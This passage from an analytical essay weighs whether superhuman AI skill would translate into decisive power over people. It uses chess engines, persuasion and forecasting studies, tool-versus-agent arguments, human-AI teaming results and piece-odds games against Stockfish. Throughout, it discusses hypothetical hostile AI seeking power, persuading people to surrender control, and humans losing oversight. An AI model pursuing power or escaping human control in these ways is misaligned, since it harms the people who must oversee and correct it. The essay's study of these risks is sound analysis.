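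They also offer evidence from human careers. Swedish men took cognitive tests on entering the army, and the average scores differ by later occupation:

| Occupation | Average score | Above the population average, in standard deviations | Annual earnings, in thousands of kronor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568 |
| Heads of companies with 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
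| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679 |

Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leading a company or a country, leaders would score in the top 0.1% on cognitive tests, about three standard deviations above average. Instead, leaders score lower than doctors, whose decisions have shorter horizons, even though leaders often earn more.

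This is fairly weak evidence about superhuman skill. Medical schools select for test performance, whereas voters and company boards also look for qualities that the test doesn't measure. In the same data, heads of companies with 10 to 24 employees score 5.8 on average, those with 25 to 249 employees score 6.2, and heads of larger companies score 6.7. This suggests some return to cognitive skill even in long-term work. The differences between Swedish conscripts are also small compared with the difference between a person and a superhuman AI.

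The weather example also has a gap, because a forecaster who can't predict more than 15 days ahead can still issue a good forecast every morning. Likewise, an agent that keeps observing and changing its plan can pursue a goal for years without predicting years ahead, and its advantages in short-range decisions may add up. Unpredictability does rule out elaborate plans that work only if a long series of guesses about other people comes true. Barak and Edelman mainly argue against such plans, which they call "three-dimensional chess". A commenter on their essay objected that an AI would need to find only one such plan that worked, so the argument has to cover every case. That standard is too demanding for a claim about what is likely, but the objection is a fair criticism of the essay's confident title.

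### Whether richer domains favour the stronger side

Yudkowsky replied to Sanders that chess is too simple to be a good guide. He argued that a weaker mind is at a greater disadvantage in a more complicated and less understood domain. He put tic-tac-toe at one extreme, because a superintelligence could not beat a short computer program at it. His example of the other extreme was a war between present-day Russia and the whole Earth of the 11th century, which Russia would easily win with tanks and, if necessary, nuclear weapons. He placed chess much closer to tic-tac-toe.

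Go gives this reply some support, because it allows many more strategies than chess. One commenter on Sanders's essay pointed out that the best Go programs play different openings from those of 2015, including early corner invasions that experts had thought bad, and that people have since adopted them. The strongest programs find more that people had missed in chess than in tic-tac-toe, and more still in Go. Another commenter applied the point to technology, arguing that AlphaZero may have found no shortcuts because chess contains none. Living cells, the commenter said, prove that molecular machinery is possible, so a superintelligence would have little reason to stick to ordinary factories.

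Neither comment measures how much the extra ideas are worth. The commenter who brought up Go added that people can still beat Go programs with a large enough handicap. Cells prove that molecular machines can exist, but not that a superior intelligence could design new ones without a long series of experiments.

Another commenter thought it at least as likely that, contrary to Yudkowsky's claim, returns to intelligence fall faster in complicated environments, which would make the weaker side's disadvantage smaller. The commenter said the Russia example is convincing only because the modern side brings its whole economy and arsenal. Two hundred people with 21st-century knowledge and nothing else might not conquer the 11th century at all. I find this objection to the example hard to answer, because the example was meant to isolate the effect of intelligence but mostly shows the effect of accumulated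 equipment.

If Yudkowsky is right, AI systems that overtake people in open domains should keep widening their lead, partly by means that experts had dismissed. If the counter-reply is right, they should level off soon after they match the best people. Which of these happens depends on why a domain is poorly understood. A better mind can do much better than people where they have simply failed to work something out, but hardly any better where the outcome is close to random.

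### A prediction that can be tested

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that chess is unusual because human slowness matters so much there. In many other areas, they expect a high "irreducible error", the error that remains however good the performer is because the events themselves are partly random. They think people are already close to that limit.

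They named two such areas. They predicted that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They made the same prediction about "persuading people to act against their own self-interest".

Narayanan and Kapoor include the condition about self-interest because they criticise earlier tests in which subjects lost nothing by agreeing, or gave up a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do voluntarily. They also concede that the predictions need to be more precise, since it is unclear how much to allow for known human weaknesses such as impatience or badly calibrated probabilities.

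*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply written a year later, calls both predictions baseless and claims that events are already proving them false. Its best point is that people understand too little to tell how random the world is, so what looks like a limit may only be the best anyone has managed so far. Its example is protein structure prediction, where accuracy had stalled at about 40% before AlphaFold reached about 90%. The example shows that people can mistake the best result so far for a limit, but it doesn't show how much randomness there is in elections.

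### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. Each participant exchanged typed messages with either a person or a general-purpose language model, without being told which. In the first three experiments, the subject was one of ten British policy positions, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

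The human side was strong. Besides ordinary people, it included winners of a four-round persuasion tournament, world championship debaters, and professional canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations. The experts could prepare and compete for £1,000 bonuses.

In the first two experiments, the AI moved opinions 13.9 points more than the control conversation did. The debaters moved them 6.0 points less than the AI did. After practising against the AI and seeing what it would have written at key moments, they were still 4.1 points behind. In the third experiment, the canvassers were 5.9 points behind the AI.

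The researchers also limited the AI's replies to about the length and speed of the debaters', roughly 50 words and a minute and a half each. Normally it would write almost 300 words in under a second. Under these limits, its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points, which left it level with the coached debaters, and it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the groups, human and AI, the number of claims predicted persuasive effect very well. Accurate claims were no more persuasive than inaccurate ones.

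This result partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument and partly undermines it. They wrote that human slowness is irrelevant in most areas, but here it seems to account for most of the AI's lead. With speed and length equalised, however, a frontier model was no better than a well-coached person, roughly as one would expect if people were already near the limit of how persuasive a given number of words can be.

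Making more claims seems to have diminishing returns. Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuasive effect rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims, so each tripling adds about the same amount. Going from 12 claims to 37 came with a gain of 4.2 points. If the pattern continued, another 4.2 points would take about 114 claims in one conversation, which few people would sit through.

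The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for that charity for seven years. They increased donations by 6.6 pence per person over the control group, and the AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

The effects mostly wore off. Five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people the researchers could reach again. The human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. Neither the AI nor the humans had a detectable effect on a new donation decision four and a half months later.

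These experiments show that AI can out-persuade trained people, but the prediction was about persuading people to act against their own interests. Changing one's mind about a policy in a survey requires no sacrifice, and giving part of a £1 windfall to charity is a smaller version of a test that Narayanan and Kapoor had already rejected. *AI is Not Normal Technology* cites suicides linked to chatbot conversations, and a man whom a chatbot may have encouraged to try to kill Queen Elizabeth II. Those cases do involve people acting against their own interests, but they don't compare the chatbot with a trained human persuader, and they can't show how often such persuasion would work on other people.

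People may well be much harder to persuade when their self-interest is at stake. Barak and Edelman remark that anyone who has tried to talk a dog out of a bone, or a child out of a toy, knows how little an advantage in intelligence can help. An AI seeking power would often need people to give up something they want to keep, such as a password or control of a company, and nobody has published a good experiment on persuading people to do that.

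### Forecasting

The evidence on forecasting bears more directly on the prediction. Scott Alexander explains in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that most AI forecasters are general language models with added software that guides them through a long research process. They are usually compared with "superforecasters", people with the best records in forecasting tournaments.

The only repeated contests between teams come from the forecasting platform Metaculus. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of the platform's analyses, reports how a team of the best AI forecasters scored against a team of professionals on the same questions. A score below zero means the AI team did worse.

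| Quarter | AI team's score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |

The professionals led every time, and the gap didn't narrow over the year. But AI has improved a great deal since mid-2025. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would pass its professionals by mid-2027, and in May the professionals still led individual AI systems.

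In July, however, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best systems on its benchmark were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters (p = 0.41 for the top system, made by Cassi AI). On questions taken from prediction platforms, which depend more on judgement, Cassi AI's system was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast.

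On 5 September 2026, AI systems came first, second and fifth in the Metaculus Cup, a four-month contest with hundreds of entrants. According to the Hindustan Times, the developer of the winning system had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the July result. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the result, but its criticisms are specific. The human forecasts on ForecastBench date from 2024, and the institute has to extrapolate from them statistically, a method it admits grows less reliable over time. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts, although teams consistently do better than individuals. Some of the questions taken from prediction platforms, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, have little to do with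 geopolitics.

The Cup also has weaknesses. Its human entrants aren't necessarily the world's best, and its questions ranged from data-centre laws to the price of oil. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, says such wins are more like exhibition results than strict head-to-head tests.

The published evidence does not contradict the prediction about forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially in teams, and nobody has shown it doing so on geopolitical questions. Their view implies parity, since systems that approach the same limit should end up with similar scores. But AI would also reach parity if it were on its way to becoming much better than people. The institute plans a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, and a clear AI lead in that round would count against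 the idea that people were near the limit.

Prediction markets offer another way to look for a ceiling. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August. Among those with enough resolved market questions, 442 did worse than the market price they had been given, and none reliably beat it. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came close. We would expect this pattern if market prices already contain nearly everything anyone can know.

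This pattern is also expected if forecasters mostly copy the market price. Good Judgment notes that forecasts from an earlier model, GPT-4.5, correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was shown. But skilled forecasters can find mistakes in market prices. Good Judgment reports that its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on American interest-rate decisions. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, though with so many people betting, someone was likely to make a very large gain by luck.

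So far, the gap between the best people and the best AI is much smaller in forecasting and persuasion than in chess. Carlsen at his peak could expect to score about one point in a hundred games against Stockfish, while the best forecasters are roughly level with the best AI, and the debaters' effect was more than half the AI's. Taken at face value, these results fit the counter-reply better than Yudkowsky's claim. But the comparison is unfair to him, because today's language models aren't as far above people in general ability as Stockfish is in chess. His claim is about what a much stronger mind could do, and these experiments didn't test one.

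Barak and Edelman's claim about horizons has been tested even less. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* observed that most of the questions with known answers had the shortest horizons. A forecaster at the AI company Mantic told the Hindustan Times that human judgement still has an edge in forecasting years ahead, though competent AI forecasters haven't existed long enough to check.

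A 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that human superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days ahead. Skill still made a large difference at ten months, well past the point where weather forecasts fail, so the limit on predicting human affairs must lie further out than the weather example suggests.

Planning also requires conditional forecasts, which these contests largely leave out. To choose between two actions, an agent has to predict what would follow from each, including the one it doesn't take. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tried conditional questions ("if this happens, how likely is that?") about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. Experts expect gradual improvement, but they think AI is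 still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions.

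## The argument that human operators supplied the missing agency

Stockfish cannot rent a server or lobby a government minister, but the people who use it can. Every narrow system has an operator with goals, some understanding of society and some means of acting in it. The argument from operators therefore counts the program and its operator as one system:

1. Together, they have goals, a model of the wider world and outside reach.
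2. They also have the program's superhuman skill at its task.
3. No such pair has gained decisive power.
4. So the program's lack of agency cannot be the whole reason why its skill did not become power.

If AlphaFold was powerless only because it lacked goals, strategic awareness and the ability to act in the outside world, then DeepMind, which has all three, should have become enormously powerful once the program worked. It didn't, so something else must also explain AlphaFold's lack of power.

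The reassuring explanation is that skill rarely becomes power, even when people know how to use it. Alternatively, the operators may not have wanted power, or the skill may have been the wrong kind. Chess can't distinguish between these explanations, because a perfect chess engine gives even an ambitious owner only perfect chess moves. AlphaFold is a somewhat better case because it helps with scientific research, which Carlsmith lists among the skills that bring power.

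To apply to autonomous AI, the argument also requires the premise that an AI acting for itself would do little better than people with AI tools. Otherwise, such an AI might gain decisive power even if those people never do.

### People with short-term AI against AI with long-term goals

Barak and Edelman defend a version of this premise. A human chess player has to play unaided, but people resisting a hostile AI would use every tool they had, including other AI systems. In their view, the contest that matters is between an AI with long-term goals and people assisted by AI with short-term goals.

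Barak and Edelman say that an agent has a goal if, in hindsight, pursuing that goal is the simplest explanation of what the agent did. Winning a chess game, designing a bridge and choosing shares to hold for a week are short-term goals. Planning how to maximise a company's value over a decade is a long-term goal because it involves far more time, complexity and other agents. A short-term system can still be agentic, and Barak and Edelman's examples include programs that drive cars or trade shares.

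The division is less clear than they suggest. A reader of their essay pointed out that the mathematician Richard Hamilton had a long-term plan for proving the Poincaré conjecture, and Grigori Perelman later turned that plan into a proof, whereas many company leaders think mainly about the next quarter.

Barak and Edelman argue that people would lose control to AI only if two hypotheses were both true:

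- A powerful AI with long-term goals will exist.
- In several key fields, only AI with long-term goals will be powerful.

They grant the first for the sake of argument and dispute the second. The second is necessary because a hostile AI would have to be stronger than future humanity, which will have short-term AI to help it. If short-term systems are nearly as useful as long-term ones, the defenders will have nearly everything the attacker has.

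As an example, they imagine two competing firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and AI runs the other completely. In the first firm, an AI adviser simulates the effects of possible decisions and may recommend one, but it has to explain why in terms that people can check. It might suggest selling a product at a loss to gain market share. The human leaders make the decision and judge the result.

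An AI chief executive would instead choose a whole strategy, which might have no short explanation and might work only if the firm kept following it. Barak and Edelman compare this to a queen sacrifice in chess that only an enormous tree of moves and countermoves can justify. They think the real world is too unpredictable for such strategies to be much use, and they doubt that a company's board would follow one blindly. They can't rule out that an AI might also have a superhuman intuition it couldn't explain, but they see no evidence for this in what deep learning has achieved.

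But an AI chief executive would not need a strategy that nobody could understand, since small advantages in ordinary, explainable decisions could add up.

Apart from the argument that skill helps less over longer horizons, Barak and Edelman's reasons concern how developers train AI. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and learns from rewards. If each step has a probability q of leading to a dead end, the chance of getting through H steps to a reward is

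(1 − q)^H

If q is 1%, this is 37% for 100 steps but about 0.004% for 1,000. Chess programs can handle this because they can replay a position any number of times, which nobody can do with a company. Barak and Edelman therefore expect developers to keep training powerful systems on short-term objectives, such as predicting the next word.

They also argue that a system trained this way will acquire a long-term goal only if the goal is connected to the training objective. Their example is GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI. If a text consists of "blah" repeated ten times, the next word is easy to predict. A model with the long-term goal of maximizing its total score on its own text could write "blah" forever, making a few bad predictions at the start so that later ones would be easy. GPT-3 doesn't do this, because its training rewarded each prediction separately.

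Even if developers built a long-term system, people might be able to extract short-term tools from it. Ideas from AlphaZero, for instance, helped improve Stockfish. People can also often check an answer they couldn't have found, just as undergraduates learn quantum mechanics with brains no better than those of the ancient Greeks.

*Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, disputes this picture of training. It argues that AI systems become more driven as developers train them to be more effective, whether or not the developers want that. It adds that AI companies are deliberately building agents because their customers want them. The second point is harder for Barak and Edelman to answer, because their GPT-3 example is about goals that appear by accident and doesn't address companies that train systems for long tasks on purpose. They can reply that they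 have already granted that long-term AI may exist, but their argument then depends almost entirely on their claim that such AI would have little advantage over people with good tools.

### How much better an agent would be than a person with tools

Katja Grace argues for a similar claim in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, where "x-risk" means existential risk, such as human extinction. She points out that "human level" keeps rising because people keep getting better tools. An AI agent that made art would have been much faster than an artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist of late 2022 with an image generator.

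Grace lists three advantages that an agent might keep over a person with a comparable tool:

- The comparable tool might not exist, if training a system to be good enough always produces an agent.
- An agent knows the final goal and can take it into account at every step, while a tool that does one part of the job can't.
- An agent's abilities work together more smoothly than a person and a separate tool do.

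She is unsure how much the first two matter. She thinks the third matters mainly for quick, minor tasks. Someone who multiplies quickly in their head may buy cheaper groceries than someone who needs a calculator, but won't make better large financial decisions, because for those the calculator is worth the trouble. So she suggests that agents might be far ahead at responding to fast-changing situations, while people with tools would still do most large, important tasks, such as advanced science.

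Grace argues that if AI agents outperform people only slightly, people will lose control more slowly and can more easily prevent that loss, for example by subsidising human involvement. She doesn't claim that people would outperform the agents. She adds that employers have a reason to prefer tools because they can't be sure of an agent's values. The owners of AI systems would also normally keep what those systems earn.

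Trying to gain decisive power doesn't fit neatly into either of her categories. Designing a weapon is a large task that leaves time for someone to consult a tool, but a cyberattack or a financial panic can be over before anyone has the chance. A small advantage in each slow task and a large one in each fast task could add up to a large overall advantage in a long conflict.

### Tool AI and agent AI

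The essayist Gwern disagrees in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A tool AI gives people information to act on, as Google Maps does, while an agent AI acts by itself. Gwern argues that agents will displace tools because they are more useful and more intelligent.

The argument about usefulness relies on Amdahl's law, a rule about speeding up part of a process. If software takes over a share p of the work and does it s times as fast, the whole process becomes

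1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. However large s becomes, this can't exceed 1/(1 − p). Gwern's example is a share-trading program with a human overseer who causes half the delay in each decision. No improvement to the program could make the whole system more than twice as fast, so a firm that removes the overseer can beat one that doesn't. As the software improves, the person causes a larger share of the remaining delay, and the reward for removing that person grows.

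Gwern also argues that an agent can always do at least as well as a tool, because it can limit itself to answering questions whenever acting wouldn't help. When acting does help, the agent can do better, for example by choosing what to learn from. Suppose a program has to find a cut-off point between 0 and 1 to within 0.001, and can learn whether any given number is above or below it. With randomly chosen numbers, it needs on the order of 1,000 examples. If it picks the middle of the remaining range each time, it needs only 10. On a larger scale, AlphaGo reached about professional level by learning to predict moves from human games, then became superhuman by playing games of its own.

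Gwern concludes too much from these examples. They show that the most skilled systems will make choices while they learn and compute, but not that those systems must be free to act among people. A program can choose which examples to study, or which part of an image to examine closely, without having any goal in the outside world. AlphaGo played millions of games against itself and still had no strategic awareness.

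In online replies to Gwern, Barak accepts that developers will build agents, and he doesn't insist that a person must always approve their actions. He sees tools and agents more as specialised for different work than as competitors. In his view, the intelligence of a system like GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, comes almost entirely from learning to predict a huge, fixed collection of text. He calls the resulting predictor an "intelligence forklift" and says that training it took 99.9% of the computing power. He regards the extra training that turns it into a chatbot or a share-trading agent as a light addition.

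This answers Gwern's claim about intelligence well, at least for models built mainly by predicting text, but it doesn't answer the claim about usefulness. If a small addition is enough to turn a predictor into an agent, anyone who has the predictor can easily make the agent, and Gwern's overseer gives them a reason to.

*Tools want to become agents* describes another way this could happen. Suppose someone asks a tool AI for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources they control. The AI is one of those resources and may be the most effective, so the best plan may be to let it act. An AI adviser could recommend the same to Barak and Edelman's human chief executive, who could refuse but might then have to accept a worse plan.

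### What the operators wanted and what they could ask

A more basic reply to the argument from operators is that operators such as DeepMind weren't trying to gain power. DeepMind published AlphaFold's method, which an organisation planning to use it to dominate others would be very unlikely to do. The record of an operator who never tries to gain power is very little evidence about whether trying would work.

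But drug companies and governments, not just DeepMind, could use AlphaFold, and many of them want money or influence. If accurate protein structures had offered a quick route to great power, some of them would probably have found it. Their failure to do so is some evidence that no such route exists, though only for this skill. Rivals also soon had similar programs, such as Leela Chess Zero and Boltz-1, which would have cut short any operator's advantage. The owner of a general AI might or might not keep a lead for longer.

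A person can also put only narrow questions to a narrow tool. Someone with AlphaFold can ask what shape a protein has, but not which companies to buy or how to win an election. For everything except protein structures, the pair has only ordinary human skill. Amdahl's law shows how much this matters, if p is the share of a project that the AI can do:

| Share of the work that AI does | Largest possible speed-up of the whole project |
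|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

An AI that does a tenth of a project perfectly and instantly makes the project about 11% faster. An AI that does nearly all of it could make the project many times faster. Defenders of the argument from operators can answer that general AI will have bottlenecks too, such as experiments that take years. These may keep the largest speed-up well below what the last rows suggest. Still, the speed-up in the first row is poor evidence about the speed-ups in the others.

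In a passage that Gwern quotes, Bostrom warns that an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, could give its operator a decisive strategic advantage. So he accepts that an operator can supply the missing agency. But he has in mind an oracle that could answer questions about nearly anything, which AlphaFold cannot do.

Human operators are also slow and scarce. Gwern reports that the US Air Force has struggled to hire and keep enough pilots to oversee its drones. Overseers may also lose skill, like drivers who follow a navigation system without thinking, and eventually cause more errors than they correct. In the persuasion experiments, the AI's lead over coached debaters disappeared when it had to write about as briefly and slowly as they did, so an AI that had to act through a person might lose much of its advantage.

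Grace's calculator example answers part of this, since a few minutes' delay hardly matters in a decision that takes months. An operator can also remove much of the delay by letting the AI handle fast decisions and keeping the slow ones. But the AI would then be acting with little direction, and its record would partly be that of an agent.

### Advanced chess

Chess has the longest record of people and programs working together. After losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov proposed "advanced chess", in which each player consults an engine and decides what to play. He drew the first match 3–3 against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in 1998. "Freestyle" tournaments later allowed teams and any kind of computer help.

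In the freestyle tournament of June 2005, good human-machine pairs could beat the best machines. ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) reported that both entries of Hydra, a chess computer with special hardware, failed to qualify, running on 16 and 32 processors. ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* describes another machine that played alone. It did very well in the qualifying stage but then struggled against titled players using engines.

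The winners were two amateurs with three computers, who defeated teams of strong grandmasters. According to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005), their American ratings were 1685 and 1398. Without computers, the higher-rated player could expect to score roughly one point in a hundred games against a grandmaster rated 2500, so the pair's strength was evidently in using the engines.

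Even in the pairs' best years, their advantage over engines depended on the measure. The computer scientist Kenneth Regan compared the two more systematically in *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*. He used Stockfish 4, a stronger engine from 2013, to check the moves in 850 performances from the freestyle tournaments of 2005 to 2008 and 849 by engines playing alone in the same years. Pairs had 85 of the 100 performances that agreed most often with Stockfish's choices, but they did slightly worse than the engines when he ranked performances by the average size of their errors.

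The advantage of pairing people with engines didn't last. Gwern describes how grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used engines to catch blunders. Later, the engines suggested moves and people chose among them. From about 2007, victories came increasingly from human mistakes that the opposing engine could exploit, including accidental mouse clicks. People eventually had little to do except prepare openings. An engine won a large freestyle event in 2017, and the best team that included a person came third. Barak and Edelman know of no major advanced chess tournament since AlphaZero appeared, presumably because the human players would be superfluous. In 2017, Kasparov still thought that a human-engine pair with the right operator could beat the best machines.

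The history partly supports Grace's point, because a person who copies an engine's moves can always play nearly as well as the engine alone. But a person who copies every move no longer decides anything. If the same pattern appeared in business or politics, people with AI tools could keep up with AI agents only by following advice they couldn't judge, which would hardly count as staying in control.

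### Experiments on people working with AI

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) looked for the same pattern outside chess. They searched 5,126 papers for experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They found 106 suitable experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, with 370 effect sizes.

Their measure, Hedges' g, is the difference between two average results divided by the typical spread of individual results. A positive value means the pairs did better. For example, a g of 0.64 means the average pair did better than about 74% of people working alone, if the results follow a bell curve.

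| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Pairs against the better of person and AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, in tasks of choosing between options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, in tasks of creating something | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where people alone beat AI alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
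| The same, where AI alone beat people alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

AI helped people on average, but human-AI pairs did worse than the better partner working alone. The result for creative tasks is uncertain because it comes from only 34 effect sizes. Explaining the AI's suggestions, or showing how confident the AI was, made no significant difference.

How well the pairs did depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier study that kept the AI's accuracy and the kind of participants the same across tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the pairs 69%. In identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the pairs 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can tell when to trust the AI, while people who are bad at it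 override the AI when they shouldn't.

A superhuman system is by definition better than its operator at its task, so the argument from operators depends on the last row of the table. That row suggests that the record of pairs understates what the AI could do alone. But the pairs still kept much of the AI's advantage. In the hotel-review task, they kept 14 of its 18 percentage points. Across all the experiments in which the AI was better alone, pairs were 0.74 above people and 0.54 below the AI, so they kept very roughly half of its advantage. If an AI's skill were enough for decisive power, an operator who wasted half of that advantage should still have gained something remarkable. Poor teamwork is therefore unlikely to be the main reason why pairs have gained so little power.

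These experiments differ considerably from struggles for power. About 85% of the effect sizes come from tasks with a fixed set of options, and in more than 95% of the systems a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of a task to the person and the AI in advance. Vaccaro and colleagues also left out tasks that neither partner can do alone, which excludes much of what a laboratory does with AlphaFold. Their data end in June 2023, so they provide little evidence about people who supervise AI agents on long projects.

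### When the record of pairs limits what an AI could do alone

An operator can always carry out a program's outputs exactly as they are. Apart from delays and copying errors, the pair can then do whatever the program could have done by acting on those outputs itself. So if a pair fails to gain power, an autonomous AI with the same skills would probably have failed too, provided that:

- the operator was trying to gain power, or would have taken an easy opportunity
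- the operator could get the program to apply its skill to that aim
- the person's slowness didn't hold the pair back much
- the operator would follow good advice even without being able to check it

AlphaFold's operators come reasonably close to meeting these conditions. Many are ambitious, they can easily request a structure, and AlphaFold's predictions come with reliability estimates. An autonomous AlphaFold would therefore have been little more powerful than AlphaFold used by a competent biologist. To that extent the argument from operators succeeds, because AlphaFold's lack of agency doesn't explain why its skill gave nobody decisive power.

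However, the limit applies only to an AI with AlphaFold's skills. A general AI that was superhuman at strategy, hacking and persuasion would have abilities that neither AlphaFold nor the biologist has, so the pair's failure to gain power puts no limit on what those abilities could achieve. Ambitious operators using a general AI would be a much closer test, especially if they let it choose its own methods and acted quickly on its advice.

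## How much material skill can make up for in chess

Sanders calculated from Elo ratings that AlphaZero should lose to a grandmaster if it starts without its queen. People have since played more than a million games against engines that start with pieces missing, and these games are better evidence than a calculation.

Chess players call a material handicap "odds". At queen odds the stronger side starts without its queen, and at knight odds it starts without a knight. An ordinary game, in which both sides start with equal forces, shows which side is more skilful but not how much material the extra skill is worth. Players can measure this by increasing the odds until the two sides score equally. An AI that turned against people would also start at a disadvantage, which raises the question of how large a disadvantage its skill could overcome.

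### An amateur against Stockfish

The blogger titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, tried this on himself. From his online ratings he estimated his strength at about 1100 on the scale of FIDE, the international chess federation. He put Stockfish 14 at 3549, a gap of 2,449 points. By the Elo formula, his expected score in an equal game was

1 / (1 + 10^(2449/400)) ≈ 1 / 1,326,000

or about 1 in 1.3 million. He suspected that his real chance was lower still, and roughly the chance of stumbling on a bug in the program.

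He then removed pieces from Stockfish's side and played it at the highest level that the website Lichess offers, with one second of computing per move.

| Missing from Stockfish's side | Games | Share that titotal won |
|---|---|---|
| Queen | 10 | about 90% |
| Two bishops | 4 | about 50% |
| Rook | about 50 | about 2% |
| Knight | a few | none |

At queen odds, he tried to avoid blunders and exchange pieces whenever he could. By the standard piece values (queen 9, rook 5, bishop and knight 3, pawn 1), he started with 39 points against 30, an advantage of 30%. After exchanging all the bishops and knights, he would have 27 against 18, an advantage of 50%, and Stockfish would have fewer pieces to set traps with.

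Rook odds were far harder, because a rook starts in the corner and does little until late in the game. Until then he was effectively playing Stockfish with equal forces, and he had usually lost most of his lead by the time the extra rook came into play. The piece values taught to beginners also understate the two-bishop handicap. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) values a pair of bishops at 7.0 points in the starting position and a rook at only 4.6.

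The 50% figure comes from only four games, and titotal was still learning how to play against the engine. Even so, he won nine games in ten against a program that should beat him a million times in a row. The AI safety educator Robert Miles had compared humanity's position to that of an amateur who cannot expect to beat a grandmaster, whatever the details. titotal replied that with an extra queen he could beat Stockfish, which is stronger than any grandmaster. He argued that there is always some imbalance of resources that no amount of intelligence can overcome, so a hostile AI that was caught early might be defeated by people, or by a less intelligent AI under human control.

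He cautioned that the experiment provides very little evidence about what advantage in a real conflict would be equivalent to a queen. He thought it would have to be much larger than having 30% more people, since generals have often won while heavily outnumbered.

He also quoted the grandmaster Larry Kaufman on how the value of a handicap depends on the player who receives it. Near the level of an international master, the title below grandmaster, an extra knight is worth about 1,000 Elo points. For an average eight-year-old it is worth perhaps 50, because the child soon loses a piece anyway. The value of an advantage in resources therefore depends on the ability to use it, which makes humanity's advantage less reassuring than the headline result suggests.

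### What Stockfish assumed about its opponent

Commenters on the LessWrong copy of *When do brains beat brawn in chess* objected that Stockfish was not playing in the way most likely to beat an amateur. Its search assumes that the opponent will always find the best reply. When it starts without a queen, it therefore rates nearly every line as lost and doesn't favor the lines in which an amateur is likely to go wrong. One commenter compared it to a hostile AI that never sends a dangerous design to a laboratory because it assumes that the staff are as clever as it is and will see what the design is for. Another pointed out that Stockfish's developers tune it on ordinary games, not on games that start with a queen missing. On either explanation, titotal measured a lower limit on how much missing material chess skill can offset.

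*Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)*, an article on Lichess, explains the first objection with rock-paper-scissors. A player who picks each option at random a third of the time can't be exploited, but can't exploit anyone either. Suppose the opponent plays rock half the time and the other two options a quarter of the time each. Random play still breaks even on average, while always playing paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter. Always playing paper is the best policy against this opponent unless they notice, in which case they can win every round by playing scissors.

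titotal's essay already contained a hint that Stockfish gives odds badly. Kaufman, then rated about 2400, said that he broke even at knight odds with students rated about 1800, and he guessed that an 1800 player could give a knight to a 1400 and a 1400 to an 1100. Three knights are worth a queen by the values taught to beginners, so if such handicaps simply added up, a 2400 player could give queen odds to someone of titotal's strength and break even. Stockfish is more than a thousand points stronger than that, but it lost nine games in ten. Handicaps don't add up so neatly, but strong players do win after giving away a queen. A LessWrong commenter noted that the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura climbed to a rating of 2500 on Chess.com while sacrificing his queen in every game, though these were fast games.

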